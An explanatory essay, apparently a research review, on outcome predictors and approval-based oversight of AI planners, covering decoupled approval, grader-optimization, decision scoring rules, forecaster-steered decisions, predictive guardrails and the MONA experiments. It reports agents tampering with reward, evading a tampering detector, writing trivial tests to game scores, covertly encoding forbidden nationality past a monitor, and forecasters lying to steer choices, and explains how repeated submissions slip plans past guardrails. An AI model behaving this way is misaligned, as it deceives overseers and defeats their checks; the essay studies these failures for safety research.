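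A planner that maximizes the rating it will receive sends the briefing, because the overseer misled by the briefing would rate that plan 25 (bottom row), while an intact overseer would rate opening clinics only 10 (top row).

Arthur instead estimates the probability p that the overseer is misled and uses the same p for both actions. Opening clinics is worth 10(1 − p) and sending the briefing is worth 25p. At p = 10%, the values are 9 and 2.5, so Arthur opens clinics. It sends the briefing only when p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

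The weakness is that p depends partly on what Arthur does. If Arthur expects to send the briefing, p is high and sending it looks best, so the expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano granted that the calculation doesn't determine whether Arthur sends it. An outsider who had already misled Hugh could also push p above the threshold.

He put more trust in two other protections. The first is to make Arthur's actions so small that no single one contains a whole attack. The second is to define Hugh's approval as the rating he would give if the action didn't happen, which limits the comparison to the top row. This definition requires ratings of actions that Arthur never takes, so someone has to supply them or a model has to predict them. It also assumes that the intact Hugh would disapprove of the hack, which he will if he understands it.

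Christiano also gave an example in which hacking Hugh doesn't make him prefer the action that hacks him. Suppose that action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but that Hugh, hacked or not, always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. A planner that wants the highest rating takes X, and gets a rating 0.1 higher than it would have got for Y. Arthur takes Y, whatever it believes about Hugh, because Hugh rates Y higher in either case.

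### Scoring an action that the planner didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turned this kind of comparison into a training method. The simplest safeguard would be for the planner to describe each action and have a person score it before carrying it out. An action then couldn't corrupt its own score, but somebody would have to stand by at every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait. At each step, the planner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses only that answer.

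Suppose the planner currently chooses between clinics and the briefing by tossing a coin. The intact overseer scores clinics 10 and the briefing 0, but this time sending the briefing adds 25 to every score the overseer gives afterwards.

In ordinary training, the planner gets scores for what it does. Clinics score 10 and the briefing scores 0 + 25 = 25, so training favours the briefing.

Under decoupled approval, when the planner asks about clinics, the answer is 10 if it actually opened clinics and 35 if it actually sent the briefing, for an average of 22.5. When it asks about the briefing, the answer is 0 or 25 in the same two cases, for an average of 12.5. The corruption raises both averages by 12.5, so clinics are still 10 points ahead. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that corruption has no effect on the average training update when it adds the same amount to the score of every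 action the planner might ask about.

The proof depends on that condition, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. Suppose the briefing adds 25 only to ratings of briefings, and the planner sends one with probability p. A question about the briefing then gets 25p on average, while a question about clinics always gets 10, so the briefing is rated higher on average once p passes 40%. This is close to Arthur's problem, since the planner learns to mislead its overseer more if it already does so often, and to stop if it does so rarely. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would still work when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

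They also assume that the approvals are accurate, meaning that the action with the highest approval is the best one in the long run. They note that decoupling may make accuracy harder to achieve, because the overseer has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

Their test used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples, with an average true reward of 1.0. One-step training on approval reduced tampering to 18% and raised the true reward to 13.4. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to 6%, with a true reward of 13.7. An agent that received its true rewards directly, and so had nothing to gain from the blocks, also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. These are averages over two training runs per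 method. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

The approval-trained agents behaved much as expected from Theorem 3.1. When their route to the apples passed a block, they threw it or carried it around, but they didn't go looking for blocks.

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering with a trained detector. The detector ended 98% of episodes for an ordinary learner that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

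In these experiments, Uesato and colleagues generated the approvals with a neural network trained as a Q-function instead of asking people, so the evaluator was an outcome predictor. It didn't penalize tampering itself, yet the planner trained against it had little incentive to corrupt the scores. This is good evidence that optimizing against a forecaster doesn't have to bring back score tampering. But the network had learned from the true rewards, which corresponds to a health service that telephones its patients. A forecaster trained on the recorded wait would approve of Plan B as strongly under decoupled approval as before, because Plan B wins without corrupting anyone's answer.

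### Aiming at the verdict

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a planner can go wrong without interfering with its evaluator. Turner criticized a design in which one part of an AI system proposes plans, another part evaluates them, and the first part aims only for high grades. Such a planner has reason to search for any plan that the evaluator overrates, because a high grade satisfies its goal even if the plan is bad.

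Turner illustrates this with two children whose mothers want them to work hard and behave well. The first child comes to care only about doing what his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behavior, while the second comes to care about the work and behavior themselves. At first they act alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mental model of his mother rates plans a little higher when they bring him near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he works less and puts more effort into being near the teacher. When he gets cleverer still, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard makes the model return a rating of ten million. The second child has no reason to write the symbols, because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

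Nobody has tampered with the mother. The problem is that an intact evaluator can misjudge an unusual plan, so neither securing the scoring equipment nor using decoupled approval helps. The same problem can arise when the grader is a mathematical function, or the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan after long thought.

The second child also relies on forecasts. In Turner's story, he foresees that he will daydream in his maths class if he keeps chatting with friends about a video game, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He uses forecasts as evidence about how hard he will work and wants to avoid mistaken ones, whereas the first child would welcome a mistake in his favour.

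A third plan in the clinic example shows how these aims differ. Plan C is a reorganisation that will achieve nothing, but it resembles successful past plans so closely that the predictor wrongly forecasts success.

| | Forecast of the recorded wait (days) | Recorded wait (days) | Real wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: open clinics | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan B: strike patients off | 15 | 15 | 45 |
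| Plan C: reorganise | 12 | 40 | 40 |

A planner that minimizes the forecast wait chooses Plan C. One that minimizes the recorded wait chooses Plan B, and one that aims to have patients seen sooner chooses Plan A. On these figures, a planner that targets the forecast isn't optimizing any outcome. It can choose a plan because the predictor made a mistake, and if someone corrects the forecast for Plan C, it chooses Plan B next.

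The table also covers the case where developers split the evaluator into a forecaster, which predicts a plan's results, and a scorer, which rates those results. A participant in the debate that followed Turner's essays pointed out that the planner could then have either of two aims. If it aims for a high score on the forecast results, it still gains from the forecaster's mistakes. If it aims for a high score on the actual results, it has reason to check the forecaster. The participant added that a planner with the second aim no longer fits Turner's description, because it isn't trying to get a high rating from the evaluator as a whole.

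A planner of the second kind would reject Plan C as soon as it found the error. But if the scorer counts only recorded waits, the planner would still choose Plan B, even with a correct prediction of its consequences. Splitting the evaluator protects against bad forecasts but doesn't fix a bad scorer.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner expected much less trouble when the planner chooses among a few simple actions, but more when an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. A plan for a health service can easily be that long. Experiments can measure how fast the danger grows with the amount of search.

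Turner's argument concerns what a finished system aims at, and it explicitly sets aside the use of grades in training. Developers use outcome predictors both to select plans and to train planners. If a system generates thousands of plans and carries out the one with the best forecast, it aims at the forecast by construction, and the argument applies directly. If developers only use the forecasts to train a planner, the planner may learn to optimize the forecasts, the waits, or something else that correlated with high scores.

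### Whether an instilled goal is any safer

Turner concluded that developers should give up on planners that aim at good evaluations and instead instil the goal itself. Shah accepted that fooling the evaluator is a serious danger but asked why instilling the goal would be better. Instead of the child she hopes for, the mother might get one who values taking on challenges that demand hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades sink.

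In Shah's other example, a developer wants an AI to make diamonds. During training the AI produces some pictures of diamonds, and the developer mistakes them for real ones and rewards it. The AI now partly values pictures of diamonds and will pursue them with all its ability. Similarly, developers at the health service might train a planner to value Plan B if they rewarded it whenever waits fell, without noticing that some of those falls came from purged lists.

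Shah thinks a fair comparison must weigh two arguments for failure. One is that the planner fools its evaluator, and the other is that the planner acquires values its developers didn't intend. Turner's essays develop the first argument, and Shah objected that Turner rejects evaluation-driven planners without weighing the second. Shah also saw one advantage in aiming at evaluations. An evaluator that doesn't yet know whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps it find out, whereas developers who instill a goal must choose which stone to reward during training.

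Turner replied that instilled values don't have to be perfect. On this view, values influence decisions in particular situations, so weakening one changes some choices without wrecking the rest. A grader has to be more accurate, because a single badly overrated plan in a huge space of plans can be enough to ruin everything. Shah answered that a grader can have errors as long as the planner can't exploit them, and that a wrong value is dangerous because the planner puts its full effort into pursuing it.

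In another exchange, one participant argued that a planner built to seek good evaluations has a motive to manipulate the grader even when the developers instill the motivation they intended, while a planner with the intended values does not. Shah objected that this compares a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. If everything went to plan, Shah said, the grader would be flawless too, and there would be nothing to exploit. Shah then asked for a scenario in which an evaluation-seeking planner causes a bad outcome, with no parallel scenario for a planner with instilled values.

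Turner's case seems stronger on the planner's incentives. An evaluation-seeker has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, so the problem grows as it considers more plans, even if the evaluator stays the same. A planner that slightly misvalues something has no reason to increase the error. But patients wait 45 days under Plan B whether the planner chose it to get a good forecast or because it had come to value short lists, and Turner offers no proven way to give a planner a concern for the real wait. Turner and Shah agreed that planners trained with the help of evaluators would probably end up with goals of their own. If so, the argument about evaluation-seekers matters most for systems that search for the best forecast while running.

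### The overseer in the planner's head

Christiano's plan for building approval-directed agents relied on iterated amplification, in which each generation of AI systems helps to oversee the next. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects that method as too weak to produce very powerful AI, but tries to save the idea of approval-directed agents.

Byrnes starts from Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), which discusses wireheading. An agent wireheads when it seizes control of whatever produces its reward, and an agent that tries to maximize its predicted future reward has an incentive to do so. Demski describes agents that instead judge each plan with their current evaluator. That evaluator therefore judges any plan to rewrite it, and usually won't approve. Approval-directed agents use a human overseer in the same way, so the overseer judges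 a plan to brainwash them before any brainwashing has happened. This is the top row of Christiano's four ratings.

Byrnes adds an example from human psychology. Alex takes pride in being honest and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by deceiving Hugh about how honest he is. But as soon as Alex considers this, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad and he tends to drop it, even if he is sure it would work. Byrnes takes this as a sign that approval-direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence, because some people already act this way.

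Byrnes names two unsolved problems. An AI system would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, many expressed in terms no person can read, so it would need a learned stand-in for the overseer. The first problem is that the stand-in's judgement may drift away from the real person's. The second is that the stand-in inherits the overseer's ignorance, a limitation Christiano had already conceded. When a reader asked what would correct imagined approval once it diverged from what is good, Byrnes replied that the essay contained no plan for aligning AI.

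The imagined overseer does well on the doctored briefing because it judges the briefing before anyone has read it. It also rejects Plan B if it resembles an overseer who cares about patients and the planner thinks of the plan as striking people off. Turner's objection still applies, since the child in the parable also consulted a mental copy of his mother and went wrong by finding plans that the copy overrated. Much may depend on whether the planner searches for the plan the copy likes best or, like Alex, only avoids plans the copy dislikes. An imitation of today's overseer would also overlook the reshuffle of appointment slots, as the real overseer did.

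## Theory: whether the forecaster has a stake in which plan is chosen

So far, only the planner has had anything to gain from the evaluation. But developers also score the forecaster, usually on accuracy, and they can check its forecasts only for plans that are carried out. If those forecasts also determine which plan is carried out, the forecaster can improve its score by changing the choice.

### Two plans and one test

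Suppose the health service can afford either a telephone advice line or evening clinics, but not both. The advice line has a 10% chance of bringing the real wait below 30 days, and the evening clinics have a 60% chance. A forecaster that has learned these probabilities reports a probability of success for each plan, and the service carries out the plan with the higher forecast. A year later, the developers compare the forecast for that plan with the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The squared difference is the forecaster's loss, which training is designed to reduce.

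For a forecast f and a true probability p, the expected loss is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by being honest. The second term measures how unpredictable the plan is, and the forecaster can lower it only by steering the service to another plan.

| Forecast for advice line | Forecast for evening clinics | Plan carried out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
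| 0.10 (true) | 0.60 (true) | Evening clinics | 0.24 |
| 0.10 (true) | 0.05 (false) | Advice line | 0.09 |
| 0.70 (false) | 0.60 (true) | Advice line | 0.45 |

The forecaster can understate how well the evening clinics would work without being penalized, because the service never holds them and nobody finds out the forecast was false. Overstating how well the advice line would work leads to the same choice, but the service then tests the false forecast by running the advice line.

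Under squared error, the forecaster gains from lying only when a worse plan is more predictable than the best one. It has no preference for bad plans as such, since a plan with a 90% chance of success gives it the same expected loss, 0.09, as a plan with a 10% chance. If every plan is more likely to succeed than to fail, the best plan is also the most predictable, and the forecaster can't gain from lying. The danger is greatest when a promising but uncertain plan competes with a near-certain failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an extreme case, using a version of the squared-error score in which higher is better. If the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, an honest expert who recommends it expects a score of 0.1. An expert who recommends an action that always leads to the same bad outcome scores 1.

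Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets as a possible source of approval for MONA, but markets have a similar problem. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and bets on the other options are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5, but the last trader knows that the true figure for solar is 1/3. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast. If the last trader corrects only the solar figure, the company picks wind and the correction earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, a poor choice, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting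 the solar figure.

### Ways to pay for honesty

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster with no influence over the result gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this guarantee fails when forecasts guide a decision. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the forecaster never gains by steering the choice.

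One way to remove the forecaster's stake in the choice is to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being tried. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability it had given to the option it chose. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

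Suppose the health service carries out the plan with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. If the loss on the plan carried out is divided by the probability of choosing that plan, the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on both plans, whichever one it favours. An honest forecast gives an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Lying that the evening clinics have a 5% chance of success raises this to about 0.63, so the forecaster no longer gains from the lie. However, the service now sets up the inferior advice line one time in ten, which lowers its average chance of success from 60% to 55%.

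A smaller chance reduces the average harm, but Hudson points out that the forecaster then needs far more training data, because the results that keep it honest become very rare. If an option is bad enough, people may also be unable to commit to ever trying it. For example, if one of the plans is to close the emergency department, the service would have to be willing to close it occasionally. This remedy is therefore hardest to use for the dangerous and irreversible plans that make advance evaluation attractive.

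The decision maker can avoid random choices by giving the forecaster a share in the result. In the clinic example, the forecaster could receive one point if the plan succeeds, minus its squared error:

score = y − (f − y)²

Here y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest forecast now gets the evening clinics chosen, with an expected score of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Lying to get the advice line chosen gives an expected score of only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. The rule works like a sale of shares that each pay one point on success. A forecaster who reports f buys 2f shares for f² points in total, and does best by buying the number that matches its true belief. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every rule that ensures honest advice when the decision maker always follows it amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome.

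That result matters a great deal for outcome predictors, because a forecaster with a share in the outcome is rewarded according to the outcome. If success means a short recorded wait, the forecaster gets a larger reward by recommending that the service remove patients from the waiting list. Hudson similarly objects that the decision maker must define a good outcome exactly, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report honestly.

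Shares also limit what the service can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a rule can give a strict incentive for honesty about a plan's expected value, but not about other details, such as the chance of a particular side effect. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a partial solution in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the decision maker knows that the options differ in expected value by at least a minimum amount, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that difference.

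Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the p(1 − p) term from the loss. If the service runs the chosen plan at several sites, it can estimate how unpredictable the plan is and subtract that estimate from the loss. An honest forecaster then expects a loss of zero from either plan, so it gains nothing by steering. However, steering still carries no penalty, because the service never tests the forecaster's lie about the evening clinics. The method also needs at least two results from the same plan, so it can't be used for plans that the service can carry out only once.

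Hudson's own solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other. The plan's unpredictability affects both equally, so it cancels out. Suppose both forecast 0.05 for the evening clinics, and the service acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. If either forecaster switches to the true figure of 0.6, the service holds the clinics, and the forecaster that switched has an expected lead of 0.55², or about 0.30, so the shared false forecast isn't stable. The proof assumes that both forecasters have the true probabilities. If the developers trained both on the recorded wait, each would honestly forecast 15 days for Plan B, and competition wouldn't correct them.

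### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In these examples, a forecast affects the result only through the choice of plan. A forecast can also change the result more directly, because people react to it. Researchers call this performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such reactions can make a forecast come true or make it wrong.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

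p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are exactly right once readers have seen them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty.

With squared error, the formula gives a forecast of 10% an expected loss of 0.09. The AI gets the lowest possible loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly false, because the probability of a run after the announcement is 94.6%, and it very probably ruins the bank.

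This happens with other formulas too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as straight-line distance.

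Better scoring rules help only in part. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, a designer can make the error as small as desired. But such a rule has to penalise mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, and if there are several fixed points, it still favours one of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, though in a narrower model with two outcomes.

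Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response can solve part of the problem. Boeken and colleagues give Covid-19 as an example. A forecast of many cases may lead officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In a simple model of this, any forecast made on its own is wrong, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be right whatever the officials do. An evaluator that forecasts each plan separately already has this advantage, as long as its forecasts affect the results only through the choice of plan. This does not remove the incentive to lie about the plan that nobody tries.

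### Whether a trained forecaster would steer

A scoring rule can reward steering without producing a model that steers, because whether a model steers also depends on how training uses the scores. Developers commonly train a forecaster on records of past plans, whose results are already fixed. Each adjustment only moves a forecast closer to what happened, so none makes the model better at influencing the service's next choice.

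Oesterheld and colleagues show that training of this kind can lead to honest forecasts even when the forecasts affect the results. The developers hold the results fixed, fit the model to them, publish new forecasts, collect new results and repeat. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The forecaster isn't aiming for a run in either case, but the bank's survival depends on where it happened to start.

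Hudson trained small models in the opposite way, in an environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, letting training take account of how each forecast changed the decision. The models became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. Models trained to beat a rival forecaster kept improving on both measures. The experiment shows that models can learn to steer decisions when training rewards it, though Hudson deliberately built in that reward.

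Hudson lists ways in which steering might arise without anyone building it in:

- The model may search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or market competition may favour forecasters that score well in use.
- A model trained only on past records may behave differently once it can influence results.
- Developers may adopt training methods that don't work by small adjustments.

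Selection seems the easiest of these to set up by accident. If the health service tries ten forecasters for a year and keeps the most accurate, it may well keep one that steered it towards predictable plans, even if nobody trained any forecaster to do so.

Unintentional errors can have the same effect. If a model wrongly gives evening clinics a 5% chance of success, the service chooses the advice line and collects no data on evening clinics, so the next version of the model repeats the error. If the model had overestimated their chances instead, the service would have run the clinics and discovered the error.

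### A forecaster with a veto

A forecaster may also care which plan the decision maker picks for reasons unrelated to its own forecasting score. Chen and colleagues describe the computer scientist Craig Boutilier's remedy, which is to compensate experts when the decision maker picks an option they like less. This remedy seems hard to apply to an AI model whose preferences nobody knows.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a forecaster with no such preferences. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that an action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This also gives the forecaster little room to persuade anyone, because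 its estimate can only lead to the action being allowed or blocked. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) had already proposed a similar limit, restricting a question-answering AI to a short list of answers believed to be safe.

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is developing the design. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the training data presents direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematics as facts. Everything else appears only as a statement that somebody made, and the central model, called the Predictor, estimates whether it is true. A press release claiming shorter waits would appear as something the health service said. The recorded wait is harder to classify. If the developers label it a measurement, the Predictor will treat the figure from the purged lists as fact.

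*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and colleagues, argues formally that a disinterested model can predict agents and their actions without choosing its own outputs to achieve a goal. The design relies on what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that training gives the Predictor no incentive to influence events through its predictions. This is meant to prevent the lie about the evening clinics, and it resembles holding the results fixed during training. Developers would still have to avoid choosing among trained Predictors by their accuracy in use, because that would reward steering again.

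Even an honest forecast of harm can be too low if the forecaster relies on the wrong theory of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) therefore proposes an upper limit on the probability of harm. The forecaster keeps a set of theories and updates the probability of each as data comes in. It then multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts. The limit is the largest of these products divided by δ × P, where P is the true theory's starting probability and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails.

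Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and predicts no harm, while a rival has a probability of 1% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. Averaging the two gives a 0.5% chance of harm, which a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow. If the guardrail instead uses the upper limit on the chance of harm, with P at 20% and δ at 5%, that limit is 0.005 ÷ (0.20 × 0.05), or 50%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The drawback is that the guardrail can block a useful plan because of an unlikely theory. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be in the set, and someone has to guess how probable it was at the start.

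If developers also score the guardrail on accuracy, the forecaster can have a stake in what it blocks. Nobody carries out a blocked plan, so a forecast of harm that was too high can't be shown to be wrong. A forecaster that steers which plans are blocked would then tend to make the guardrail too strict. That is safer than making it too lenient, unless doing nothing is itself harmful, as it is for patients on a waiting list.

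Early results with predictive guardrails are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents and found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain actions gave some useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also make agents complete fewer tasks, and it cost much more to run.

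### Planners that learn to pass

Rejecting plans whose forecast harm exceeds a limit gives a planner less reason to exploit the forecaster's mistakes than maximizing forecast benefit does. A planner that maximizes forecast benefit always gains from finding a plan that the forecaster overrates even more. With a limit on harm, a plan forecast to harm nobody and a plan just inside the limit both pass, so a planner that already has a safe plan gains nothing by looking for the forecaster's mistakes.

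The advantage shrinks if the planner can keep trying. Suppose every plan it proposes would harm 50 patients, and the guardrail blocks any plan predicted to harm more than 10. Suppose also that the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. A single plan then gets through about 2% of the time. If the planner can submit 100 different plans, at least one gets through about 90% of the time.

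Training the planner on the veto gives it a direct incentive to get plans past the guardrail. If a plan earns 10 points when it passes and nothing when it is blocked, training reinforces whatever turns a blocked plan into one that passes. The planner earns the same 10 points whether it removes the harm or makes the harm harder to foresee, for example by describing the plan in a way that misleads an honest forecaster. Once a plan passes, lowering its predicted harm further earns nothing, but the incentive still applies to every harmful plan that the guardrail catches. The tampering detector in Uesato and colleagues' experiment failed in this way once an agent trained against it.

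Developers can keep the guardrail's verdicts out of the planner's training, but they would also have to avoid picking the planner whose plans pass most often. The guarantees for Scientist AI also don't extend to the planner. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses goals that arise within the Predictor, and acknowledges that someone could still use the Predictor as part of an agentic system. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends checking consequential actions with the Predictor before an agent takes them, and adding other, partly independent controls. It also recommends having the Predictor estimate an action's benefits as well as its harms. If the software then picks whichever action has the best balance of the two, it is maximizing a forecast again, and any error in favour of one of the planner's actions makes that action more likely to be chosen.

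## Experiments: agents trained on an overseer's forecasts

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a planner that learns from forecasts behaves like one that learns from results. They built three small tasks in which a flaw in the scoring rewarded a multi-step hack. On each task, they trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). MONA prevented the hack in all three tasks, but the hacking returned when they calculated the approval from simulated results instead.

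### How MONA trains an agent

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest Q-value, which is the reward now plus the expected total of later rewards. MONA replaces the second part with approval, so it favours the action with the highest

reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A MONA agent therefore learns to prepare for the future from the overseer's forecasts, while an ordinary agent learns to do so from what happened after its earlier actions.

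Suppose the clinic planner asks for permission to edit the waiting-list database, and a month later uses that access to remove patients from the list, which cuts the recorded wait by 25 days. As in the password example, ordinary training credits those 25 points to the request as well as to the removals, while MONA bases the request's reward only on the overseer's judgment of it when it was made. Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step hack because no single step is enough to carry it out.

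The protection fails if the 25 points come back through the approval, so the approval must not depend on observing what the agent's action led to. This rules out a common way of scoring steps automatically, which is to finish the task from each step and see how well it goes. The overseer may still use a hand-written rule, a model trained on people's ratings, an AI judge or even a long research project. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer scores it, although this gives the agent more opportunity to make a bad action sound good.

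A MONA agent can do better than the expert whose foresight it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the total reward an expert would collect after that step, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent picks the best move assuming the expert will make all the later ones, then does the same at the next step. But the theorem only covers the reward the designers wrote down, so if that reward is the recorded wait, it only guarantees a recorded wait at least as good as the expert's.

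### Writing tests, then code

In all three tasks, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent received scores from the same source. They differed mainly in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

The agent in the coding task was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. Given a simple programming problem, it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give, and then wrote the program. A second copy of the model, which training left unchanged, checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

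Suppose the agent earns 0.1 for writing ten varied tests and 0.8 for a program that passes eight of them. If it instead writes one trivial test ten times, the tests are still valid and correct and still earn 0.1, but an almost empty program passes all of them and earns 1. Ordinary training rewards the agent's choice of tests with the total, which is 0.9 for the varied tests and 1.1 for the trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards that choice only with the 0.1 that either set of tests earns, so its training doesn't favour the trivial ones.

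Ten runs of each method went much like this. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was typically repeating one trivial test. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, the agent wrote a test with a list already in order and a program that returned the list unchanged. This scored slightly better than sorting because leaving out the sorting command made the program eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent finished with the higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen.

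Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA didn't succeed just because its agent never found it. The overseer didn't foresee the hack either, because the judge ignored test coverage, which is what the hack exploited. The result is therefore stronger evidence for short-sighted training than for forecasting.

The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement through training. They say that without this instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, but the model had nothing new to learn from MONA.

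### Loan decisions

In the loan task, the same model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarised the application, leaving nationality out, and then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality.

The team generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent gained 1 point for making the rewarded decision and lost 1 point for any other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

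Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above it. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 points on average from either agent, so the ordinary agent's summaries must have carried the forbidden information undetected. To check this, the team changed the nationality on each application and nothing else, keeping the rewarded answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality, while the MONA agent's score barely changed.

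One run had a bug that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still passed it on covertly instead of mentioning it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried. If so, an agent can learn to hide information from a monitor even when there is no penalty for being caught.

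Since the monitor almost never deducted anything, the MONA agent got very little guidance on how to write a summary. It reached 0.4 mainly by learning to make good decisions from neutral summaries. Like the coding task, this experiment tests what happens when later rewards can't reinforce an earlier step. It provides less evidence about what happens when an agent optimizes against a detailed forecast.

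### A camera that ends the game

The third task, Camera Dropbox, used a much more detailed forecast. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and push both into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses only 0.2 points and gains 1. By the designers' real standard, the second box loses a point, so blocking the camera is worth less than stopping after one box.

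Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer's approval by working out the best policy under the real standard and calculating how well it would do from each position. With exact approval and training on one step at a time, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. Optimizing against this forecast of results didn't bring the hack back, but the forecast assumed a policy that behaved as intended. This is like a health service that knows the real wait and assumes an honest manager will carry out the rest of the plan.

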